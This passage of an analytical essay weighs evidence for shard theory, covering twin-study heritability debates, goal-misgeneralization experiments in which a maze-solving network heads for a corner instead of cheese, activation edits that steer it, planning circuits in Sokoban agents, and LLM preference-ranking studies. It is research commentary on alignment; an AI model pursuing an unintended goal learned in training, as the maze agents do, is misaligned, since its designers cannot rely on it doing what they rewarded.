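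Chan also expected significant path dependence, but he thought that if training pushes agents to score highly on a wide range of tasks, it should weed out idiosyncratic values that cost them reward. In the discussion below his theses, where Chan posts as LawrenceC, Turner argued that training can't select for behavior that never occurs. For example, suppose a program that plays the video game StarCraft could earn a million points from a glitch by performing 300 precise actions in a row. It would almost certainly never try that sequence, so training would never strengthen it.

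Turner also complained that the claim that training selects for reward maximizers needed so many qualifications about data, exploration and task difficulty that it no longer predicted agents would maximize reward even during training. Critics make much the same complaint about shard theory. Turner did put numbers on his own view, giving a 2–5% chance that agents would end up deciding mainly by something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they would care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake. The lower estimate is a real commitment, because finding many agents of that kind would count against it. The higher estimate is harder to test, because "at least somewhat" covers such a wide range.

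Experiments on language models support path dependence for some training methods but not others. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained eleven versions of a model to answer survey questions with different mixtures of Democratic and Republican opinions. They then trained each version further on new mixtures to see whether its first preference would go away.

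When the later training consisted of imitating example answers, the first preference disappeared, and all eleven versions became evenly balanced at a roughly even mixture of opinions. With DPO, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, an even mixture left each version close to where it had started. When the later training included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, for some starting points no mixture could restore the balance.

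The GRPO result is roughly what one would expect from shard theory. GRPO samples several answers from the model and compares their rewards, so it has little to learn from when nearly all the answers are the same, as Liu and colleagues point out. A model that always gives the Republican answer never gets a reward for the Democratic one. It is stuck for much the same reason as the agent that repeats its first success. But this wasn't a preregistered prediction of shard theory, and the first preference came from imitation instead of reward.

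*Value Drifts* (2025) found similar persistence. After a model had learned from example answers, its stances on topics such as abortion stayed largely the same through further training by three methods, including reinforcement learning. This supports path dependence but fits poorly with the claim that reward creates values, because the later reward hardly changed them. The result may hold only for datasets like the two in the study, which are widely used but may contain little relevant to abortion.

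Shard theorists only sometimes make the claim about architecture, which is that a large enough transformer (the usual design for language models) and a large enough convolutional network (a common design for image recognition) should acquire qualitatively similar values if they get the same training data in the same order. Two such networks that consistently pursued different things would contradict this claim. But a defender could reply that the networks weren't large enough or that their values weren't different enough, so testers would need to define "large enough" and "qualitatively similar" beforehand.

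Chan doubted the claim because of the networks that learned clock arithmetic. A small transformer used three to five frequencies to represent the numbers, while a simpler network of comparable size used up to fifty. The networks that Saha and colleagues trained also differed in internal organization depending on the rule their neurons used. But in both cases the different networks learned the same tasks, and two networks could likewise reach the same preference in different ways. Liu and colleagues found that a model's tendency to exaggerate the majority opinion in its training data depended more on the training methods and their order than on which of three language models they used. That slightly favors the claim, but all three models are transformers of about the same size.

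One critic asked whether a human with a dog's brain would grow up to have different values. A proponent said yes, because such a brain would have different rewards and abilities. This is sensible, but it limits the claim to cases where rewards and abilities stay the same, and in animals a change in the brain's layout will often change both.

The third claim, that engineers can reliably shape values, is in some tension with path dependence. If early events matter a lot, then values may depend on accidents of training as well as on the rewards that engineers choose. Researchers could separate the two by training agents on several reward schedules, with many random starting points for each, and then measuring how strongly each agent pursues some goal. If $V$ is that measurement, then

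$$\text{share due to the schedule} = \frac{\text{variance of } V \text{ between schedules}}{\text{total variance of } V}$$

A share near zero would contradict the claim. A share near one would show that the schedule matters, but engineers would also have to predict which schedule produces which value. Liu and colleagues found that using DPO before GRPO produced less exaggeration than the reverse order, but they changed the order of training methods, not the order of rewards. Turner's description of how one might train an AI to care about diamonds is a sketch, not an experiment.

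### Are values heritable?

Udell admitted in his overview that shard theory failed to account for some known facts about people, and that these might falsify it. In October 2022 Miller argued that many such facts came from genetics. People's values are partly heritable, and he didn't think this was consistent with a theory in which genes provide little more than a few simple rewards.

Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that is due to differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the two kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, then

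$$h^2 \approx 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

where each $r$ is the correlation between twins of that kind. For example, if the political views of identical twins had a correlation of 0.6 and those of fraternal twins 0.4, the heritability would be about 40%.

Miller's largest source was a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers on 17,804 traits, with data from more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 49%, and growing up in the same family usually made little difference. He put the heritability of political values at about 40%, and cited studies that found some heritability in religious belief, moral judgment, taste in food and attitudes to parenting. One reader pointed out that such studies nearly always compare people within a single culture, so they can't show how much the culture itself matters.

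Pope replied that shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability, although it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. So Miller's figures don't refute the theory. But heritability is also almost useless as a test of it, since 20% and 70% might both fit the theory and Pope didn't say what level would count as extreme.

Turner gave a good reason to think a heritable trait needn't be built in. Mathematical ability seems to be heritable, but our distant ancestors had little use for advanced math, so evolution probably didn't build a circuit for it. Genes might instead affect how a brain region learns, for example by changing how its neurons first connect. Genes could influence political values in the same way.

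This reply accounts for Miller's finding, but as it stands it could explain the heritability of any value, because it doesn't specify which learning settings matter or what values they lead to. Miller asked why some people become addicted to fentanyl and others don't. A reader who liked shard theory accepted that the theory was incomplete until someone described the free parameters that genes can adjust. If someone named a setting, such as how quickly a person learns from disappointment, researchers could measure it in young children and test whether it predicts their values as adults.

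Others replied that genes influence the environments people enter. A child who inherits a talent for sports may spend years on teams and come to value loyalty. A twin study would count some of that loyalty as heritable even though the child learned it from experience. This is true, but almost any theory of learning can use the same explanation. A stricter version, in which genes affect a value only through the surroundings people choose, would be testable. It predicts that where people can't choose their surroundings, identical twins should be no more alike in that value than fraternal twins.

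In the most promising reply, Miller argued that shard theory implied heritability should fall as people grow up, because genes set up the reward system before birth and learning then takes over. The heritability of intelligence instead rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found a similar rise for helpful behavior between the ages of two and seven.

Pope answered that Miller had the prediction backwards. An untrained agent acts at random whatever its reward function, and its behavior increasingly reflects that function as training continues. A person's inherited reward system likewise keeps influencing learning throughout life. Steven Byrnes added that people need time to find the ideas and ways of living that suit them. A child whose inherited responses would make authoritarian ideas appealing won't become an authoritarian until somebody presents them.

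This reply follows from the theory's account of learning, and it predicts that heritability should rise with age. That rise was already known, so it can't count as a success for shard theory, but the reply has other consequences that researchers could check. For example, if Byrnes is right, the heritability of political values should rise faster among young people who meet a wide range of political ideas than among those of the same age who hear only one. The reply may also conflict with an analysis of 24 personality studies, cited by Miller himself, which found that heritability fell slightly with age. Defenders could answer that personality traits are different, but that would be an ad hoc rescue unless they explained in advance which traits should become more heritable with age and which should not.

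Miller also attacked the assumption that the cortex starts largely untrained, citing brain scans that showed genetic influence on wiring throughout the cortex. Pope and Turner replied that this evidence fitted their assumption, which concerns only the detailed connections. It allows genes to influence even the general pattern of wiring within a region. In the same way, engineers choose the layout of an artificial network before they fill it with random numbers.

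This makes the assumption weaker than many readers probably took it to be, but it still rules something out. Turner's example is that the genome doesn't build a circuit for recognizing dogs. If researchers found one already working in the cortex of an animal that had never seen a dog or anything similar, that would be strong evidence against the assumption.

Pope also offered a numerical argument for it. The human genome has only about three billion base pairs, far too few to specify each of the brain's connections separately. But a short program can produce a very large pattern if the pattern is regular enough, so the argument doesn't rule out a genome that builds complicated circuits from a few rules.

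Turner also argued that genes can't attach a fear directly to an idea such as death, because they can't determine in advance which neurons will represent that idea in a particular person. Miller replied that animals inherit many ways of avoiding death. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them. Turner accepted that evolution produces such adaptations, but denied that it could specify a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death.

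He also doubted that how well animals are adapted could settle the matter, because we notice the dangers that animals have evolved to avoid and easily overlook the ones that evolution could not prepare them for. This is a fair objection to Miller's evidence, but it means that the evidence can't support Turner either. To test his claim, researchers would have to study how a fear develops, for instance by raising animals without the experiences that are supposed to teach it.

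Turner didn't think the whole theory depended on the assumption about the cortex. But he said that if the assumption were false, he would put less weight on the founding post's analysis, because evolution might have found ways of shaping values that the post had left out.

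## What did the maze experiments predict and find?

In early 2023, Turner and two researchers he was mentoring, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, looked for shards in an artificial network, where questions about the genome don't arise. They chose a network that other people had trained to find cheese in mazes, because it sometimes went past the cheese.

### The mouse and the cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of agents that stay competent in new surroundings but pursue a goal their designers did not intend. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a randomly generated maze, which ranges from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. The mazes have no loops, so any two squares have only one shortest route between them. At each step the network receives a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze and assigns probabilities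 to the four moves and to staying put. It has no memory of earlier steps. The only reward comes when the mouse reaches the cheese, which also ends the run.

Langosco's group trained 15 of these policy networks, each with 3.5 million parameters, and varied where the cheese could appear. For one network, the cheese was always in the top-right square. That network learned to go to the top-right corner and still went there when the experimenters later put the cheese elsewhere. For the other networks, the cheese appeared at random within the top-right 2×2 squares, the top-right 3×3, and so on up to 15×15.

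Turner's team mostly studied the 5×5 network, which reached the cheese in nearly every run by the end of training. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

The 5×5 network is more interesting than the one whose cheese never moved. If the cheese is always in the corner square, a mouse that cares only about corners gets every reward, just as a mouse that cares about cheese does. With a 5×5 region, a mouse that simply went to the corner would often miss the cheese by a few squares, so one might expect training to produce a plain cheese-seeker, or perhaps a mouse that goes to the top-right region first and then looks around. Shard theory suggests instead that the network would have at least two separate pulls, one toward cheese and one toward the corner, each strongest in mazes that resemble the training mazes.

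### What people predicted

Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to write down their expectations before the team published anything. The team had just finished its first round of experiments, and Turner reported that each member had recorded predictions along the way. He committed to publishing the results whether or not they were impressive or confirmed his hunches. Readers couldn't see the team's predictions, so this was less strict than publishing predictions before an experiment, but the commitment guarded against the usual habit of publishing only successes.

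For the central question, readers were asked to divide 100% among three possibilities: the network has a single objective that it plans over, it has several goals that are active in different contexts, or it has "something else weirder". Shard theory favors the second. Three readers gave a full set of numbers in the comments.

| Reader | One objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
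|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Second | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Third | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Average | 33% | 32% | 35% |

Three forum volunteers are a tiny sample, but as a group they were almost as uncertain as possible. That is promising by Popper's standard, because it suggests that people who didn't start from shard theory would not have taken several contextual goals for granted.

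It is hard to decide who was right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the project's paper, concluded that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals". But the team had also found that the mouse's behavior was not just a mixture of seeking cheese and seeking the corner, and a stricter judge might have called that weirder. Another item asked how likely it was that "we will conclude" that the network combines a cheese-seeking policy with a corner-seeking one. Several readers gave this between 60% and 85%. One wrote "conclude what you want%" instead of a number, which is a fair complaint, because the outcome depended partly on the judgment of researchers who were proponents of the theory. The team could have avoided the problem by naming a measurement and a threshold.

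Turner said that a retrospective post would give the team's own answers. That post does not seem to have appeared, so nobody outside the team can score its members on the central question. A few of Turner's other predictions are public, about which distances affect the mouse's choice and about ways of editing the network.

### When does the mouse take the cheese?

In some mazes the cheese is on the way to the top-right corner, so the mouse's route can't show whether the cheese or the corner attracts it. The team therefore looked at mazes with a fork, a square where the mouse has to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. They generated 10,000 mazes and dropped those without a fork and those with cheese in the old 5×5 region, which left 5,239. They then looked for maze features that predicted whether the mouse got the cheese.

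Three distances turned out to be useful:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to take the cheese when any of these was longer. With all three, Mini and colleagues could predict the outcome in 82.4% of mazes. Someone who always guessed that the mouse would get the cheese would be right in 71.4%. The three distances therefore reduced the errors from 28.6% to 17.6%, which removes

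$$\frac{28.6 - 17.6}{28.6} \approx 38\%$$

of them. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the mouse chooses its moves at random according to the network's probabilities, and two runs in the same maze can end differently.

The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, and by itself predicted the outcome in about 77% of mazes. In one maze the mouse took a four-square detour to get cheese that was fairly close to the top right. In another it ignored cheese two squares from where it started. This fits a cheese shard that formed while cheese was always near the top right and is weaker in situations that look different.

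Turner was most interested in the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Before the project started, he proposed one experiment on the mouse's behavior, to check whether this distance still matters once the number of steps is taken into account. An agent planning to collect reward should care only about how many steps away the cheese is. But a shard that responds to the sight of nearby cheese might respond strongly to cheese on the other side of a wall, even if the way around is long. Turner derived this prediction from shard theory in advance, and the theory could have failed the test.

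The first analysis seemed to confirm it, but the evidence became weaker when Grietzer looked more closely. The two distances between the fork and the cheese usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.886, so it is hard to tell which one matters. Leaving either out lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance made no difference. Grietzer and Turner came to believe only weakly in the effect, and Turner wrote that in hindsight he would not have made it a headline result.

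The main text of the paper, which came out later that year, makes a stronger claim. It describes the pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by how close the cheese looks, and doesn't mention the second batch. A footnote adds that the findings were mostly consistent across more than a dozen of the other networks, which is some support for the effect. But even if the effect is real, closeness on the screen may matter because of how the network is built, whatever its values are like. It is a convolutional network, which processes a picture in small patches and passes information between neighboring patches layer by layer. Halfway through, cheese in the corner of the picture can influence only about a tenth of the numbers in each grid that the network computes.

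One reader who answered the questionnaire expected the mouse to go for the cheese when the cheese was near, because a convolutional network can easily learn a rule that works the same way all over the picture. The reader also thought that straight-line distance would matter rather than distance through the maze. This reader had talked to the team about the results and admitted to being "a bit spoiled", so the prediction doesn't count for much as a forecast. But it shows that someone could reach the same expectation without using shard theory, in which case the effect would not favor the theory over its rivals.

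### Editing the network

The team also looked inside the network for whatever drew the mouse to the cheese. They used activation editing, which means changing the numbers inside a network while it runs, without retraining it. About halfway through, the network computes 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers whose positions correspond roughly to positions in the maze. Grietzer and Turner found eleven channels with high values at the cheese's position. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved with it.

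Mini and colleagues tested whether the rest of the network gets the cheese's location from these eleven channels by running the network on one maze with the channels' values replaced by those from another. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when both mazes have cheese in the same place. Across 200 mazes, it changed the most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the cheese was in different places and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

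So the channels carry the location, but the 11% shows that they carry something else too. An earlier version of the test measured how much the swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves, averaged over all the squares of a maze. The change was 1.26% when the cheese was in different places and 0.88% when it was in the same place. Turner found this difference a bit weaker than he would have expected. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the cheese's location made hardly any difference.

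In the most striking result, the team changed one number out of 32,768, setting a value in channel 55 to 5.5 when the cheese normally produces about 0.6. The mouse then often went to the part of the maze that matched the edited position and ignored the real cheese. This worked well for places close to the route from the start to the top right, and much less well elsewhere. Turner guessed that editing about eleven numbers could send the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about one time in seven.

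Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one. In 13×13 mazes, the typical probability of each correct step toward the target was 0.695 with eleven channels edited and 0.647 with one. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either, so the network must have other circuits that respond to cheese, which the team did not find.

Turner suspected that the single edit would work, but was so eager to try it that he didn't write down a prediction. He did record predictions about a second kind of edit. For that edit, the team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations throughout a run, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork fell from 81% to 3%.

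Turner then tried to make a vector for the top-right corner by comparing an ordinary maze with one that had an extra corridor leading up to the corner. He gave his first attempt a 30% chance of working, and it worked. Adding the vector drew the mouse toward the corner. He also gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would work on at least seven of the other 14 networks, whose behavior he had avoided looking at. It worked on about a dozen. One of the exceptions was the network whose cheese had never moved, which doesn't detour for cheese anyway.

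A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. These two score 0.49 and 0.04, an average of 0.265, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 Turner would have scored by saying 50% both times. Two predictions are far too few to judge his forecasting, and he erred on the side of caution, which is to his credit. But his doubts suggest that shard theory gave him no strong reason to expect either result.

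When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, each had roughly its usual effect. This fits the idea of separate shards, since he probably couldn't have adjusted the two pulls independently if a single circuit produced both. However, a double dissociation would also require an edit that removed the pull toward the corner and left the pull toward cheese intact. Subtracting the corner vector should have done this, but it had almost no effect. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, either. Turner wrote that he did not know why.

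### A wish for cheese, or a belief about where it is?

A reader of the team's first report asked why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation. Moving the cheese should change where the mouse thinks the cheese is, not how much it wants cheese. An edit to channel 55 might therefore only deceive the mouse about where the cheese is.

Much of the evidence supports the reader's view. A cheese vector from one maze usually did nothing in another unless the cheese was in about the same place in both. After the team subtracted the vector, the mouse often behaved exactly as it did in the same maze with no cheese. Grietzer had already suggested that the edit stopped the network from detecting cheese in one part of the picture. This would also explain why adding the vector had no effect, since the network already detected the cheese.

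Turner answered that motivations must be made of parts that are not themselves motivations, and that finding those parts will feel strange the first few times. Grietzer added that different channels seem to promote cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Turner's point is a good one, and Freud's defenders needed the same reply when critics said that the ego and the id were little people.

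But the reply doesn't make the experiment a test of shard theory. A mouse that planned perfectly and had one fixed objective, to get cheese, would also go to the wrong place if it were deceived about where the cheese was. To distinguish the two accounts, an experimenter would need an edit that makes the mouse less inclined to go to the cheese without changing the network's record of where the cheese is.

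A later study, done as a project for an AI safety course, came closer to separating knowledge from influence. It tested the same network in a maze with no inner walls, with the cheese in different places. The cheese strongly affected the mouse's direction when it was nearby and hardly at all when it was far away. In the network's later layers, the cheese's effect on the activations shrank sharply once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

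A simple classifier could detect from the network's activations whether there was cheese in the maze, with perfect accuracy at most layers and about 90% at the layer that chooses the move. So the network represents cheese even when it barely affects the network's moves. One could describe this as a shard that is inactive although the information it needs is available. The result is good evidence that cheese's influence on the network depends on the situation. But the author had predicted from shard theory that the later layers would lose track of distant cheese, and then found that the theory fitted this result as well. The author also warned that the study showed only correlations, and that the network had not been trained on mazes like these.

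The wall-less maze raised a problem for the other supposed shard, the one for the top-right corner. The mouse headed for that corner when it was near the edges, but in the middle, with no cheese around, it had no clear preference for any direction. If there is a corner shard, something about edges or walls seems to activate it.

### More than two shards

Turner's team had run into a similar problem. In some mazes the mouse settled at a spot on the right-hand side, well below the corner, instead of going to the cheese or the corner. The team admitted that they had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had written off cases like this as "exceptions". They noticed the mistake only shortly before publishing, and then concluded that there were more than two shards.

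The team deserves credit for reporting this. It is also a small example of what Popper complained about, because the theory doesn't limit the number of shards, so an observation that doesn't fit two of them can always be taken as evidence of a third. A commenter on TurnTrout's prediction post had warned that someone who records only a prediction has a lot of freedom to explain an error away while keeping the assumptions they are most attached to. The commenter suggested writing down what to expect if an assumption is true and what to expect if it is false. The team could have written that, if the network has exactly two goals, the mouse should almost never settle anywhere else. They would then have had to give up the assumption of two goals at the first exception. To make the third shard more than an ad hoc rescue, they would need to say what it pulls toward and use that to predict where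 the mouse will stop in new mazes.

### Could one objective explain the mouse?

On a simple utility-theoretic account, the mouse assigns a fixed value $C$ to the cheese and a fixed value $K$ to the corner, and each step of delay multiplies a value by some number $\gamma$ less than one. If the cheese is $c$ steps from the fork and the corner is $k$ steps away, the mouse should go for the cheese when

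$$C\gamma^{c} > K\gamma^{k}$$

This formula doesn't include straight-line distances. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner was the best predictor of what the mouse did, so Grietzer and Turner concluded that utility functions this simple won't work.

However, they proposed a slightly more complicated function that might. Suppose the mouse gets some value on every turn, and more the closer it is to the corner. It also gets a fixed bonus for standing on the cheese, prefers value sooner rather than later, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the run. The mouse would then lose little of its regular value by going to cheese near the corner, and cheese many steps away would be worth less to it. That accounts for the two effects they were sure of. They did not fit the function to the data and doubted that it would predict the mouse's choices well in detail, but they said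 it deserved "a fair shot".

They also pointed out that statistics on the fork alone can't decide between the theories. A mouse whose priorities change as it moves through the maze may make the same choice at the fork as a mouse with one strange but unchanging utility function. An experimenter would have to follow the same mouse through many squares of the same maze and check whether its choices fit together. They suspected that a description in terms of shards would be shorter than any utility function that worked equally well. They didn't make this comparison, but it would be a reasonable way to choose between the theories, because needing an extra term for every odd result would count against a utility function.

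A newer study suggests that fixed preferences can describe some maze agents quite well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black diamond. Most of the agents learned to find one object and then a second. Brown and Young next put each agent in mazes with two objects, including many it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. They tried to summarize each agent's choices by giving every object one score, so that

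$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the rest. Nothing in the training required this consistency, since the agents had only ever learned to find one object at a time.

This gives some support to fixed objectives, but the formula is the same as the one in Lang's version of shard theory, with scores in place of total bids. The theories differ over whether the scores stay the same when the situation changes. Brown and Young counted choices over 100 runs for each pair of objects, so an agent that preferred crosses when they were close and diamonds when they were far away would still have received an average score for each. To test shard theory, someone could fit the scores separately for near and distant objects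 and see whether the ranking changes.

### The bet on DreamerV3

A commenter on the team's statistical report thought the network was too weak to show much about more capable agents. The commenter predicted that as agents get better, describing them as pursuing a single goal will become more accurate than describing them as collections of shards. Turner disagreed and offered to bet. He pointed out that the network reached the cheese in nearly every training run and that a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer had also learned the task, so size was not the problem.

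The commenter proposed repeating the experiment with DreamerV3. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3 as a general reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment. It handled more than 150 tasks without separate tuning and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. In the team's first analysis, the original mouse got the cheese in about 69% of the mazes. The commenter would bet at even odds that a DreamerV3 mouse with the same training would get it more than 90% of the time, and gave about a 20% chance of more than 99%. Turner would be "somewhat surprised" by the first result and "very surprised" by the second. He offered to read up on the algorithm and give his own odds, but the discussion ended there. The commenter was willing to pay a small bounty to whoever ran the experiment, but nobody seems to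 have done it.

It isn't clear what the result would have shown, because if the new mouse got the cheese 95% of the time, a shard theorist could say that it had a stronger cheese shard. Turner also said that shard theory for language models wouldn't "gain or lose a ton either way", because those models mostly improve through more data and parameters, not through cleverer reinforcement learning. He may be right, but if failing this test would have been only weak evidence against the theory, then the original mouse's behavior can't have been strong evidence for it in language models either.

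The same discussion did produce one prediction that people could check immediately. The commenter expected the network trained with cheese in a 15×15 region to get the cheese more than 95% of the time. Turner replied "Nice prediction!" and included a graph from Langosco's study. Both agreed that this wasn't a hard test, since a 15×15 region covers most or all of many mazes. Turner had also found a few runs in which that mouse missed the cheese. Still, the result shows that the pull toward the corner weakens when training is more varied, so the two-way pull in the 5×5 network may come partly from its narrow training.

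### Can such networks plan?

The commenter also asked whether a bigger network could learn an explicit method for finding paths. Turner thought this was "basically ruled out" unless the design changed quite a bit, because search is awkward to implement in a deep convolutional network. Later studies of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, are relevant to this question.

The main agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move. Thomas Bush and colleagues could read its plans from its activations, including which way it would push a box off each square. The agent built these plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the plans improved when the researchers made it wait a few turns before moving.

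They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's activations to mark the short route as one it would never take. In the most successful version, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts, against 27.8% with random edits of similar size. When they tried to make it push a box the long way round, they succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, against 4.1% with random edits. These edits changed the agent's route but not its destination, whereas Turner's edit to channel 55 had changed where the mouse was going.

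Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some channels store the direction the agent will push a box from each square, and connections between the channels extend a path one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can take its place.

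Turner made an exception for altered designs like those of these agents, so they don't contradict him. But *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also reports evidence of planning in a ResNet, a more ordinary deep convolutional network. This suggests that he was too confident. Whether a typical agent would learn to plan in a typical environment is still an open question.

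Shard theory doesn't depend on the answer, since shards can influence a choice between plans. Sokoban has only one goal, so a game with two kinds of prize would test the theory better. Researchers could check whether the same planning circuits serve whichever prize the agent is pursuing.

### Did shard theory predict the results?

Before the experiments, Turner made two predictions from the theory. One, made informally, was that an agent trained in mazes would develop several pulls, and the other was about straight-line distance. The network does seem to have several pulls, but Langosco's study had already shown that a mouse trained with the cheese in a small region gets the cheese only some of the time when the cheese can be anywhere. The team added evidence that features of the maze affect which pull the mouse follows. The evidence for the prediction about straight-line distance is weak,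 and the network's design could explain the effect anyway.

Turner thought the results also counted against a rival view, that training selects whatever behavior earns the most reward. If that were true, he argued, the 5×5 network should always go to the cheese, because going to the corner isn't enough to earn the reward. One reader asked whether anybody actually held this view, since it would also imply that networks simply memorize their training data, and the reader had never seen anyone predict that. Turner's argument also has a gap, because a mouse that always goes to the top-right region and then looks for cheese would earn full reward in training and still ignore cheese elsewhere. Several people who answered the questionnaire expected roughly that behavior. The actual mouse sometimes turns aside for cheese far from the corner, but it behaves more like this than like a pure cheese-seeker.

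The editing experiments drew less on the theory. Turner got the idea for the cheese vector from other researchers' work on "truth vectors" in language models. After seeing it work in a few mazes, he gave a 60% chance that the same method could quickly change what influences a language model's decisions. He later called this his most successful prediction, but it is about how easily people can steer networks, and someone could have made it without knowing about shard theory.

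So shard theory mostly helped the team decide where to look. It led them to expect conflict inside a network that others might have dismissed as badly trained, and they found some. But the theory was also supposed to predict an agent's values from its history of rewards. Langosco's 15 networks would have been a good test of this. A shard theorist could have written a formula for how strongly the cheese attracts the agent as the training region grows, then checked it on networks that nobody on the team had looked at.

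Brown and Young have since done something similar. Their model describes an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how these change as each stage of training rewards the agent for reaching its target. The model then predicts which objects the agent will choose in mazes the agent has never seen, and it works on kinds of training that they didn't use to build it. It also helps explain two patterns they had observed. Agents remained somewhat attracted to the features of their first target after learning to seek a second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as color, the agents valued the second target's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Pope and Turner would probably welcome both findings, since they show that early rewards affect what an agent can learn from later ones. But Brown and Young were inspired by the psychology of conditioning, and their model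 has no shards that switch on in one situation and off in another.

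## Do language models' values depend on context as shard theory expects?

In the 2023 discussion that produced the proposed bet on DreamerV3, Turner also thought people would make good predictions about GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, if they modeled it as having shards, and bad predictions if they modeled it as pursuing one objective. He thought the same about humans. The commenter he was debating expected the single-objective view to become more predictive than the shard view as systems improved, at or even below human-level ability.

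Turner's offer to bet covered this claim, but nobody set any terms. Setting them would have been hard, because an agent made of shards can still choose actions by their expected consequences, so showing that GPT-4 plans ahead wouldn't have settled the bet. Turner denied the narrower claim that GPT-4 searches for whatever best serves an objective that stays the same across situations.

The disagreement suggests two tests. If the commenter is right, more capable models should have preferences that fit together better, and the same preferences should guide them in different situations. If Turner is right, a model's preferences should change with the situation, and we should be able to predict from its training history where a given behavior will appear.

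### One ranking for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran something close to the first test. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and put the options in both orders, which gave them a probability for each choice. They then looked for scores that would reproduce those probabilities:

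$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is an outcome's average value to the model, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that value, and $\Phi$ converts the difference between two outcomes, scaled by their variances, into a probability. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time.

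Such scores might not exist, because a model could prefer a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Mazeika and colleagues found that these cycles were rarer in models that did better on a broad test of knowledge, and made up less than 1% of cases in the largest models. The fitted scores also predicted choices that hadn't been used to fit them, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models.

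The commenter predicted this trend, and shard theory gave no particular reason to expect it. But it doesn't refute shard theory, because the models made all of these choices in much the same situation. If the situation determines which shards are active, a model that always faces two short sentences and a request for one letter may always use the same shards, and their combined influence could easily produce a consistent ranking. Brown and Young's study of maze agents had the same limitation.

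Mazeika and colleagues did vary the situation somewhat by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabeling the options and placing the questions after long software logs. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. This is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on trivial details, although even after a software log the model was still answering the same A-or-B question. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option they had scored highest a little over 60% of the time.

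One of their findings fits poorly with a fixed objective. They offered models $1,000 now or another sum after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum $V$ after $t$ months is worth

$$\frac{V}{1 + kt}$$

for some constant $k$. Suppose $k$ is 0.1. Then $1,500 in a year is worth about $682 today, so the model takes the $1,000 now. If we push both payments back by two years, the $1,000 is worth $294 and the $1,500 is worth $326, so the model prefers to wait. An agent like this would plan to wait for the larger sum and then change its mind as the smaller one came close, rather like the person who hides the Oreos. The study didn't check whether GPT-4o actually reverses itself this way. People also discount hyperbolically, so the model may simply have learned how people answer such questions.

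### Changing the question

GPT-4o's fitted scores implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favored some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

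A defender of the fixed ranking could say that the model's preferences are real but too weak to show up on a five-point scale. A ratio of ten to one is hard to reconcile with preferences that weak, but the two studies measured preferences differently, and a ratio computed from a fitted curve may exaggerate a weak tendency.

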